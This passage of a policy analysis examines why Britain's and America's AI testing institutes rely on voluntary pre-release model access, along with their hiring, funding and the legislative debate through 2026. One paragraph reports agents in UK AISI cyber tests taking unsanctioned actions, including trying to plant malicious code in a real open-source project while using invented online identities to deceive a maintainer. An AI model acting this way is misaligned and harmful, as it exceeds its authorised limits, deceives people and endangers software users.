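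Reputation is another motive. A company that cooperates can tell customers and politicians that government experts have examined its model, although the institute insists its tests are not safety certificates. The results may also make the product look good. Oli Ritchie, a British writer on AI policy who favours regulation, points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos emphasised the model's increased capabilities as much as its risks. CEPA also credits the institute's hires from DeepMind and other leading developers with building trust among the companies, which would find it easier to hand an unreleased model to people they already know.

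Finally, a company may agree because it fears what a government will do if it refuses. Araujo and colleagues thought this threat probably helped the first institutes to negotiate, and the timing of later agreements gives the idea some support. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American agency in August 2024, President Biden's executive order had already invoked the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry. The order used the Act to require companies training the largest models to share certain safety test results. When Google, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, the White House was considering a new order on testing before release. Goldman reported that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to drug approval.

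In Britain the threat was Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won the election that July, and by November OpenAI and Anthropic were working with the institute. The threat may explain this, but so may the institute's better tests and year of experience by then. Later events suggest that fear of British law was not the main motive. In August 2026 Ritchie was still urging the government to keep its promise, yet Anthropic had shared Mythos with the institute that April, and OpenAI was about to share Astra.

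American threats have been more believable. In June 2026 Washington imposed temporary export restrictions that cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models. Having recently lost foreign customers this way, Anthropic had good reason to comply when the same government only asked it to withhold a model from the British.

To the extent that companies cooperate because they fear government action, voluntary access depends on powers that governments could use. The agencies have no powers themselves, but they belong to governments that can pass laws and, in the American case, restrict exports. A testing body with no government behind it could offer the same free expertise, but companies might be slower to respond.

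### Would powers drive the companies away?

Reserve powers may help, but the best-known argument against giving the agencies powers of their own is that doing so would reduce trust in them. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper for which the Tony Blair Institute brought together people from industry, academia and civil society, recommended putting UK AISI on a statutory footing but warned against making it a regulator. It argued that AISI had earned respect for its technical expertise, and that regulatory powers would undermine its position as a trusted and independent body.

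The paper based its proposal on the National Data Guardian, a British office that is legally independent of the health department. The Guardian issues guidance, while a separate regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has the power to enforce data protection law. The Tony Blair Institute wanted UK AISI to have the same kind of legal independence so it could keep working productively with industry.

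The warning seems to rest on the idea that testers learn most when developers show them unfinished models and talk openly about problems. Developers will do so only if they don't expect the information to lead to a fine or a ban. On this reasoning, a tester that could impose either would still receive whatever the law required, but developers would no longer be open with it, and the testing would be much less useful.

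Drug regulation is an awkward case for this argument. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that pharmaceutical companies must give regulators evidence of safety and efficacy, that they often help to shape the standards, and that the regulator still decides whether a product can be sold. The companies cooperate because they cannot sell their products otherwise. Defenders of the trust argument could reply, though less convincingly as the young science of AI testing matures, that drug regulators know fairly well what evidence to ask for, while AI testers still depend on developers to tell them where to look.

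Ritchie accepts the worry and proposes splitting the roles. UK AISI would remain a tester without powers, a separate regulator would enforce the rules, and strict limits would govern what information could pass between them. Ritchie argues that financial services solved a similar problem decades ago, and that companies already trust UK AISI not to pass confidential information to existing regulators such as Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority. The Tony Blair Institute's own proposal is somewhat weaker on this point, because it would have UK AISI share relevant information with sector regulators, partly to help them hold developers to their safety commitments. Companies would care where the findings went even if the tester could not fine them, and Ritchie's proposal deals with this more directly.

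The split has a drawback, though. If the institute found something alarming in an unreleased model and the developer disagreed about how serious it was, the regulator might not learn of the dispute because of the strict limits on information. The law would have to make the developer report the finding or allow an exception for grave dangers, and companies would then wonder how broad the exception was.

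Ritchie also thinks that voluntary access could fail just when a government needs it most. As models become more dangerous, a company has more to fear from what testers might find. If the institute tells a company about a new risk and the company releases the model anyway, anyone the model later harms could use the warning as evidence of negligence, so the company might prefer not to know. Ignorance would not fully protect it, since courts can also ask what a careful company ought to have known, but a government warning on file would make its defence harder.

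The evidence for this is mixed so far. Anthropic gave the institute the original Mythos, the model it considered too dangerous to release, so the most worrying findings did not deter it. The institute did lose access a few weeks after Ritchie wrote, but the known cause was White House pressure, and neither fear of liability nor distrust of the institute seems to have played a part. The trust argument was no better as a prediction, since UK AISI had stayed out of regulation for nearly three years and still lost access.

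British legal powers might not have saved it. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in 2024 that Britain could make access a condition of operating in its market of nearly 70 million people. Such a law might have covered Claude Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models, though it would have left their developers facing conflicting demands from two governments. It would have given Britain much less leverage over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to a set of American organisations, so there were no British sales to block.

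Pressure for such powers has still grown. In September 2026 a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory independent audits. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made up of British MPs, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

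### A condition met, with a weakness attached

Testing required access to models, and developers gave it voluntarily. They offered models before the British institute existed, and the largest developers were working with it within a year of its launch. In the United States, developers kept sharing unreleased models after a change of administration. This access was enough for officials to build an agency around testing and keep it going.

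Without pre-release access, the institute would still have plenty of public models to test, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's help. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. In most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. An institute that lost all voluntary access would therefore see cyber dangers some months late, a serious handicap for a body meant to prevent surprise.

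The weakness was there from the start, and testing exposed it more than other work would have. An agency can fund research or convene experts without a developer's consent, but it needs that consent to test an unreleased model. It also needs the developer's own government not to object, as events in September 2026 showed. Judged by access alone, pre-deployment testing was a poor fit for an agency without powers, because it was the activity that companies could most easily stop. Premise 2 explains how such an agency could test models at all, but any reason for preferring testing to work that needed nobody's permission has to come from the other premises.

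## Hiring machine-learning researchers quickly

Premise 3 of the institutional fit argument is that testing attracts scarce technical staff quickly. This requires both that the agencies hired quickly and that testing was the reason. Britain hired quickly. But the American agency did the same work, also without legal powers, and stayed small, which makes it harder to credit testing with the British success.

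### From one researcher to more than a hundred

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the British taskforce in June 2023. Its parent department then had about 1,500 civil servants and one full-time frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth and Rajkumar were hiring by July. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, up from three when Rajkumar was the only one. The recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft, two safety non-profits and a university research centre. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, agreed to become research director while keeping his university post.

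Seven weeks later, a second report by the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the team's combined experience at 150 years. The new arrivals included Jade Leung, who had led OpenAI's work on the governance of advanced AI. Combined experience can make a new team look stronger than it is, because a few senior people can raise the total quickly. In February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). Their combined experience had grown only to 168 years since November. Two early members were also leaving, including Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI whose recruitment the taskforce had announced in October.

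The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) recorded that its technical team had passed 30 by May 2024. The institute was also planning a San Francisco office to recruit from the American industry. It now reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year. The Star's figure of roughly 100 employees in May 2026 apparently covered all staff, so either the institute has grown since or one of the counts is imprecise.

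By these figures, the technical team grew by nearly three people a month up to February 2024, and by a little over two a month between May 2024 and late 2026. That is quick for a government starting with one researcher, but growth did not speed up as the institute's reputation grew. The figures are net of departures, so the institute may have been hiring faster than this.

### A start-up with Treasury controls

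Hogarth called the taskforce a start-up inside government, but the department's ordinary financial rules still applied. The Treasury controlled the taskforce's spending, the department's most senior official answered for its accounts, and staff followed the usual rules on conflicts of interest and later jobs. The taskforce was more like a start-up in its access to power. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the Secretary of State, and Oliver Ilott left his job running the Prime Minister's domestic private office to become its director.

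The taskforce also relied on outsiders for skills it lacked, so it could start testing before it had hired many testers. Its first partners included ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for the ability to copy themselves, and Trail of Bits, a security company whose lead on the project had run the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex. By February 2024 it had more than 20 partner organisations.

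The British civil service normally has to fill jobs by fair and open competition, but leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can exempt appointments from this requirement when the service's needs justify it. After the institute asked for help in 2024, the Commission piloted "class approvals", which let the institute make several appointments within agreed limits without seeking permission for each one. Candidates still had technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission later expanded the pilot and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

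The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 appointments at the institute for the middle of 2025. Pay Band 2 is a senior grade, normally that of a director, but the Commission counts people whose salary reaches that level, which is probably why research and software engineers appear on the list. All 15 were temporary, for 24 months. Every other entry, including those at the Foreign Office and the competition regulator, was a secondment. The institute thus hired people faster but not permanently, and it has to replace or reappoint them every two years.

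The institute also pays outside the normal scales. Its first adverts offered £85,000 to £135,000 when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000, according to the technology news site The Stack. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, a more detailed advert, lists total pay of £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, only £68,770 of that is base salary and £76,230 is a "technical talent allowance". Even so, The Star reported that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some of them described the job as a "tour of duty". The institute has since advertised for someone to work on "senior pay and technical allowance issues" (AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*), so pay is evidently still a difficulty.

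None of these exemptions depended on testing. The department argued to the Commission that the team had to start quickly and needed skills it could not find elsewhere in government. An agency set up to do basic research on AI safety could have made the same argument. The class approvals also came too late to explain the first wave of hiring, since the institute approached the Commission in 2024 and already had its 23 researchers by early February.

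### What the recruits were offered

Hogarth thought the taskforce's hardest problem was persuading leading researchers to join. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote in the second report. He described that mission as building the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. This is the best direct evidence for premise 3, because Hogarth was doing the hiring and used testing to recruit.

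The AI Security Institute's current offer to recruits is broader. Its careers page lists pre-release access to several frontier models, plenty of computing power, freedom from product pressure and the chance to publish. Only the access to unreleased models is closely tied to testing. The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor visas, while its non-technical staff must meet civil service nationality rules. This would widen the pool of technical candidates even if the institute did work other than testing.

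Some of the best-known recruits were not primarily testers. Geoffrey Irving, who joined from Google DeepMind in early 2024, was known mainly for "debate", a proposed way of aligning AI systems more capable than humans. Chris Summerfield is a neuroscientist. The 2025 list of exceptional appointments includes a head of testing, a head of alignment and a data scientist working on how society can withstand harm from AI. These people may have joined partly because testing had made the institute well known, or they may have wanted to work on AI safety in government and would have joined even if the institute did little testing. Nobody seems to have published a survey of the staff, or of people who turned the institute down, that would settle this.

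### The American agency

The American centre is the best available check on whether model testing attracts researchers, because it also tested models and lacked legal powers. Yet in October 2024 it still had only about a dozen staff and $10 million, while the British technical team had passed 30 people in May. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic.

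The gap between CAISI and the British institute was still wide in mid-2026. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, including $5 million from a $10 million loan. The British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, which suggests that CAISI had about 30 people. A bill before Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million.

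The choice of a new director in April 2026 shows how little control the centre had over its own recruitment. The Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, but switched to Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding. Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quoted an official who said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, and that people attributed this partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. The two accounts differ on whether Burns had formally started, but someone four days into a job could well still be onboarding.

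Burns's history would have been an advantage in London, where Leung and Irving were both former OpenAI employees. An agency that tests frontier models has to recruit largely from the few companies that build them, so it can lose staff as well as access when its government quarrels with one of those companies. Recruits may also bring their old employers' views with them, which could give developers influence over the agency.

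Britain has also had conflicts of interest to manage. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the taskforce, when the company was worth a small fraction of its 2026 valuation. Pawan Mudigonda, now a research director at the institute, came from Google DeepMind.

### Money, politics and method

Money probably explains much of the difference in size. Before the taskforce had hired its team, the British government promised it £100 million, more than ten times the American agency's budget. But the British institute has six times the American agency's money and only about three times its staff. It also spends money on other things, including grants to outside researchers.

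Political backing is harder to measure, and Britain had both advantages, so comparing it with the United States cannot show which mattered more. Hogarth's team had the Prime Minister's personal support. The American centre lost its chosen director, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Researchers who care about publishing would find such a centre less attractive, even if the tests interested them.

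Yet testing itself may have helped to attract researchers. Transformer reported that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and Paul Christiano, who joined under Biden, was still its head of AI safety. CAISI had little money and an uncertain future, so it would have struggled to keep such people on dull work. This suggests that testing helps an agency attract a few very good researchers, while its budget and political standing determine whether it can hire a hundred. If so, premise 3 is true in a weaker form, and Britain's quick hiring owed a good deal to conditions largely unrelated to testing.

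Britain has kept funding the institute under a different governing party. The 2025 spending review gave it £240 million, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported, and in October 2026 the government announced another £120 million. The October package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the latest increase came after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models had put pressure on governments to act. Ministers might have spent more on AI security after such incidents whatever the institute had been doing, so the increase may not be evidence of the loop between results and money that a selection account needs.

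### Did researchers bring testing with them?

Testing may not have attracted the first researchers. If they arrived already committed to evaluations, the agency tested models because of who worked there. The dates from the first year help to distinguish these two explanations.

| Date | Staff | Purpose and testing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rajkumar joins the department | The government announces a taskforce to help Britain build and adopt safe AI |
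| June 2023 | Hogarth arrives and finds one frontier AI researcher | Three developers promise early access to their models |
| July 2023 | Hogarth and Rajkumar are hiring for the taskforce | |
| September 2023 | Combined experience passes 50 years | The taskforce describes its mission as evaluating frontier risks and names ARC Evals as a partner |
| November 2023 | Combined experience is about 150 years | The new institute lists evaluation first among its functions |
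| February 2024 | The institute has 23 technical researchers and announces Irving's appointment | Pre-deployment testing has begun |

The research team as a whole cannot have brought testing to the agency. The developers promised access in June, before the team existed, so most recruits joined a body that already expected to examine frontier models. Irving and Summerfield came after evaluation had become the institute's first function. If they had chosen the agency's main task themselves, they would probably have picked something closer to their own work.

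A handful of people could still have steered the taskforce toward model testing. The government's description of the taskforce changed between April and September, from adopting safe AI to evaluating AI's risks, and Rajkumar and Hogarth were there for most of that time. Hogarth credited Rajkumar with influencing many of Britain's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety. The taskforce's advisory board also included Christiano, a co-founder of the organisation behind ARC Evals. These people knew of an existing method and of others who could carry it out. Hogarth wrote that the Prime Minister had given the taskforce its mission, but he wrote this in September, after the description had changed.

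Documents from before Hogarth's appointment would be the most useful evidence, especially the taskforce's first terms of reference and whatever request led the companies to promise access. If officials were already asking for access to run evaluations, they had chosen the method before almost all the staff arrived. If they wanted access for research in general, the early recruits and advisers probably turned that plan into a testing programme. On the public record, it seems most likely that a few insiders and advisers settled on testing, which then helped them recruit the rest of the staff.

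That order is compatible with the institutional fit explanation only if those few people chose testing partly because it would attract others, and there is no public evidence that they did. In the first progress report, Hogarth instead argued for testing on its merits, saying that without tests by a neutral third party, AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

### Recruitment at a body with powers

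The EU AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers. In May 2024, the European Commission expected the office to have more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. The Commission advertised for technology specialists that spring, on contracts governed by the EU's general staff rules. Those rules set pay by grade, and the grades were not designed to compete with AI companies.

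The planned total is larger than the British institute's staff count at that time, but the British count covers only technical researchers. Hiring speed is also hard to compare, because the British taskforce began with a chair who reported to the Prime Minister, whereas the AI Office grew out of an existing part of the Commission and had a law to prepare for. If the office hired machine-learning researchers more slowly, its pay and procedures could explain that as easily as its legal powers could. A fair test of whether legal powers deter researchers would need a regulator that matched the British institute's pay and hiring speed.

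### How small is small?

Testing takes a lot of labour, so it suits the small new agencies described in Premise 1 less well than the argument implies. Ilott and Leung wrote that the British institute's sets of tests took thousands of hours to build, and testers have to keep adding to them as models improve. A body with a dozen staff could more easily collect reports of harm or convene experts. The agencies' lack of powers favours testing more clearly than their small size does.

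Whether an agency is too small also depends on how much it has to test. Under a plan that OpenAI published in June 2026, CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release, but it could not block one, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, concluded that the requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". With too few testers, CAISI would miss the deadline, and the requirement would only delay the release.

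Khan was writing about a legal requirement, but voluntary testing faces the same limit. Even if developers offer every new model to an agency of 30 people, it can test only some of them thoroughly or all of them superficially. Khan counted roughly five frontier developers, each of which may release several models a year. The British institute can cover more of them, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn it against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset.

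According to Transformer, OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and a related model, Fable, list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported findings that the developers did not publish. But if its small staff partly explains the difference, the American agency adopted a method that it had too few people to use fully.

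## Doing without legislation

Premise 4 of the institutional fit argument is that testing needs no legislation. The record clearly supports this narrow point. The British institute was testing unreleased models ten months after the government announced the taskforce, and the American agency was doing so by the end of 2024, although neither Parliament nor Congress had passed an act for the purpose.

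How much the institutional fit explanation accounts for depends on why governments did not legislate. If they were unable to, testing was one of the few things their new agencies could do. If they could have legislated but preferred not to, the agencies' lack of powers was a policy choice, and the reasons for that choice may also have led to the testing.

### The British case for speed

The British government decided to do without a new AI law before it set up a body to test models. Its white paper of March 2023 set out five principles, on safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. Ministers wanted existing regulators to apply them sector by sector, as Professional Security's *MPs on AI* explains, and did not want a regulator for AI alone. They announced the taskforce a month later. Its lack of legal powers therefore followed from an earlier general policy on AI, and the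 institutional fit argument requires this order of events.

Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, defended the policy before a House of Lords committee on 28 November 2023, the month the institute opened. According to the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he had no philosophical objection to legislation but thought nobody anywhere yet had the knowledge and evidence to write a good law for frontier AI. He expected binding requirements to come eventually, and described the voluntary agreements with developers as a way to test, adjust and bring the industry along in the meantime.

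Lizzie Greenhalgh, the department's deputy director for AI regulation, was more direct about the practical advantage. Greenhalgh said that without a statute "we can do things right now, today", and that the institute could get on with its work during the time legislation usually takes. This is probably the closest any official has come to stating premise 4 in public. Greenhalgh was describing a policy already in force, so the remark does not prove that speed was the deciding reason for it. But it dates from the institute's first month, before critics had given the department much reason to invent justifications.

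Recent experience also gave reason to worry about delay. The Online Safety Act had become law only a month before the hearing, four and a half years after the white paper that proposed it. Camrose also valued speed in other parts of AI policy. He thought the AI Council, an advisory body of experts, had slowed the department down by tying its work to quarterly meetings, and the government had replaced it with a pool of experts whom officials could consult at any time.

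The institute was also funded without an act of Parliament. Camrose put its budget at about £65 million a year and £400 million in total by the end of the decade, on condition that the institute kept showing its value. Ministers could start it quickly because Parliament did not have to approve a new body, and later ministers could cut it just as easily.

Two of Camrose's other answers fit poorly with the idea that testing suited an agency that would never have powers. In one, he presented testing as a source of evidence for a future law, which would make the lack of legislation temporary. In the other, the Bishop of Leeds had asked what sanction a company would face for ignoring the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that, unless the company had broken an existing rule, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate quickly.

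Within months, most of the large developers did something close to refusing, reportedly releasing models in spring 2024 without giving the institute early access. No law followed, though the July 2024 general election partly excuses this because it left the government little time to pass one. The Commons science committee, reporting before the election, was worried about the lack of access, according to Computer Weekly. Its chair, Greg Clark, said the next government should be ready to legislate quickly if existing regulators lacked the powers they needed.

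### Labour's promise

Labour came to power promising binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and it repeated the promise in office. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records that the new government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon publish a consultation on its proposals. The government also promised the institute a statutory footing, but no powers over companies, to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. According to a 2025 briefing by the campaign group ControlAI, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, went further and said that Labour would work to make the developers' voluntary commitments mandatory.

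Neither promise had produced a law by November 2026, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety and governance of frontier AI. Labour had won a large majority in 2024, so at least from then on, the government had the votes to pass a law and chose not to.

The delay also weakens the argument from speed. Waiting for an act would have held up the first tests in 2023, so it made sense to start without one. But Parliament could have legislated while the testers worked, so speed is a poor reason for still having no act three years later. Greenhalgh's point can help explain why Britain adopted testing, but not why testing stayed voluntary.

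### Capability instead of statute

By the summer of 2026 ministers were defending voluntary testing on other grounds. The fullest defence is in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), from a hearing on 8 July with the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard asked whether it was satisfactory that the institute could not make companies hand over their models.

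Narayan replied that Britain already had the outcome that mattered, access to models before release. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States got such access because a statute required it. Yet Britain was the only country outside the United States testing closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. It had won this access through "capability, not statute", and Narayan asked why the government should replace a method that worked with an untried one. He did not rule out a statute later.

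Maynard thought the access was worse than it sounded. He said the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that its results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were interim and came from a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee details. Both could be right, because an agency can test a model fully and still run out of time to check the version the company releases.

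Narayan's case is weak in assuming that a law would replace the existing method. Most critics want to add legal powers to the institute's expertise, and the British government could in principle have both. Narayan described the institute's access as "very tenuous", which is usually a reason to look for something firmer. His better argument was about the limits of any British law. When Maynard pointed out that Britain could not stop a release, Narayan agreed, but added that it also could not stop capable Chinese models that anyone can download. On this view, Britain must harden its defences whatever it does about American developers.

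A month later, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported Narayan's July defence alongside the news that agents had gone beyond their instructions in UK AISI's own cyber tests. In 10 of 122 runs in late July, the institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried and failed to get malicious code into a real open-source project, inventing online identities to win over one of its maintainers.

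These incidents complicate the case for a legal duty to test. They make it more urgent to know what models will do, but they happened during testing, with internet access on and some safeguards off. A law that required such tests would also have to regulate the testers. eWeek adds that Parliament would have to decide whether a required test covered only the underlying model or also the agent built on it, with its tools, passwords and network access. Drafting such a rule would be difficult, though regulators of other technologies solve similar problems.

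### Copyright and the factory inspectors

Pressure for a bill grew in September 2026, after reports that AI agents from American developers had attacked government systems in several countries. Narayan first answered that Britain already had enough law. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he told an audience at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, he said, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

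John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that this overstated English law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil claim from the owners, which is much less restrictive than a ban. In any case, copyright law would apply to training done in Britain, but the models that worry ministers come from abroad.

In a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister argued that governments need expert institutions as well as laws, and named the AI Security Institute as one (Narayan, 2026). Narayan recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills of the Industrial Revolution, but that they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The remedy was the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors.

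The history is accurate, but it supports the critics at least as well as the minister. The Factory Act 1833 created the inspectorate and gave inspectors the right to enter mills and to make and enforce rules. Britain already had factory laws by then but almost nobody to enforce them, whereas its more than a hundred technical specialists in 2026 had no law to enforce. Narayan partly accepted the point, promising in the same speech that the government would legislate "wherever necessary", which left the timing open.

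### The proposals for powers in 2026

Several groups outside government had already taken positions on legislation. On 13 July the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for release and step in when someone identified harm. It said UK AISI had world-class technical ability but no link to any body that could act on its findings, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The proposal was more specific than the institute's 2024 one, which called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary approach and for closer work with existing regulators.

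The government made its own proposal through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in Parliament, which is about protecting essential services such as hospitals and utilities. On the day of Narayan's speech, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that ministers would explore strengthening the bill to cover AI systems that escape human control and the reporting of near misses. Ministers tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October.

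Accounts of what the amendment would do differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to help the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On that reading, it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. The clause could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre used its model, because the law might then treat the developer as a critical supplier.

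Smith opposes the clause and objects that ministers introduced it so late that Parliament had only one real chance to examine it, on 26 October. As a critic, Smith has reason to read the wording broadly, just as the government has reason to describe it modestly. If Smith is right about its reach, though, the clause would give Britain its first power to demand tests of a frontier developer's models. Both accounts could be accurate, since ministers would decide through secondary legislation how much of a broad power to use.

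The amendment evidently did not satisfy MPs. In *Guardrails for growth*, agreed on 10 November and published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed as missing the powers to obtain models and to restrict or halt their deployment. The MPs said that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access nor action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's. They want a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and a regulator separate from UK AISI. Keeping the regulator separate would leave the testers' trusted relations with developers largely as they are.

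By convention a government has two months to reply to a committee report, so the formal answer is not due until January 2027, but the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, has already answered informally. In an interview on 6 December, reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026), he said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. He feared that Britain would lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law, and thought that no single country could pass one alone. Officials also feared that UK AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator were created.

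By early December 2026, the government had therefore moved to take some powers through a cyber security bill but had rejected a general duty to submit models for testing. Not everyone in the state agreed with the rejection. A few days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

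There is some evidence on how much a law might reduce access. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no AI law and the EU had a demanding one, so regulation might account for roughly four percentage points, though the two markets also differ in other ways, including data protection and competition law. The figures are also little evidence about testers' early access, which British ministers lost for a time in September 2026 without having passed any law. Reynolds's fear is reasonable, but the size of the danger is uncertain, and doing without a law did not remove it.

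### American powers in other hands

The lack of legislation means something different in the United States, because the executive branch already had strong legal powers. President Biden's 2023 executive order led to both voluntary testing by the American institute and compulsory safety reporting under the Defense Production Act. When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the reporting requirement lapsed, but the agency and its agreements with developers survived. This is some of the better evidence for premise 4, since the part that lasted did not depend on legal compulsion.

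In June 2026, the Trump administration again chose a voluntary approach. The president signed an order calling for a framework under which companies could give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release, to protect critical infrastructure from cyber attack. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that an earlier draft had reportedly allowed 90 days. Citing the Wall Street Journal, it also reports that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

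Within a fortnight the government acted in a much less voluntary way. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The earlier order had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the law and security publication Lawfare, concluded that the country now had a licensing system in practice. Britain was affected too, as Byrne remarked at the July hearing that Washington had delayed British access to advanced models in recent weeks.

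The sequence suggests that officials did not trust voluntary means when a model worried them enough. The US Commerce Department contains both CAISI and the bureau that administers export controls, so it had a way to compel developers even though CAISI did not. CAISI's lack of powers reflects how the government divided its work, so that lack is hard to call a constraint on the government itself.

The defence of premise 4 is that export controls are a poor substitute for a testing law. They can stop a company from supplying foreign users, but they do not entitle a tester to a copy of an unreleased model or time to test it. CAISI still needed the developer's agreement for that. However, the threat of another withdrawal would make agreement much easier to get, and a developer that had lost two products for nearly three weeks would think hard before refusing the department's testers.

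The voluntary framework remained private. The White House announced on 3 August that it was final, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measures testers would use, or a starting date. The public had only the outline in the order, which asks companies to share previews of powerful models, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

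Congress could not have kept a statute secret in this way. Legislation is slow partly because the people proposing it must publish a text and defend it, and a government that avoids the delay also avoids the scrutiny. Outsiders cannot tell how strict the framework is for developers, so they cannot tell whether the companies that follow it are giving anything up.

### What CAISI lost

The executive branch can redirect an agency that exists by executive decision. In June 2026, while the administration was carrying out its new order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other parts of government. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

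By November the agency's position had weakened further. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), two anonymous former officials said that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the agency. CAISI had no permanent director because Chris Fall had resigned within a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

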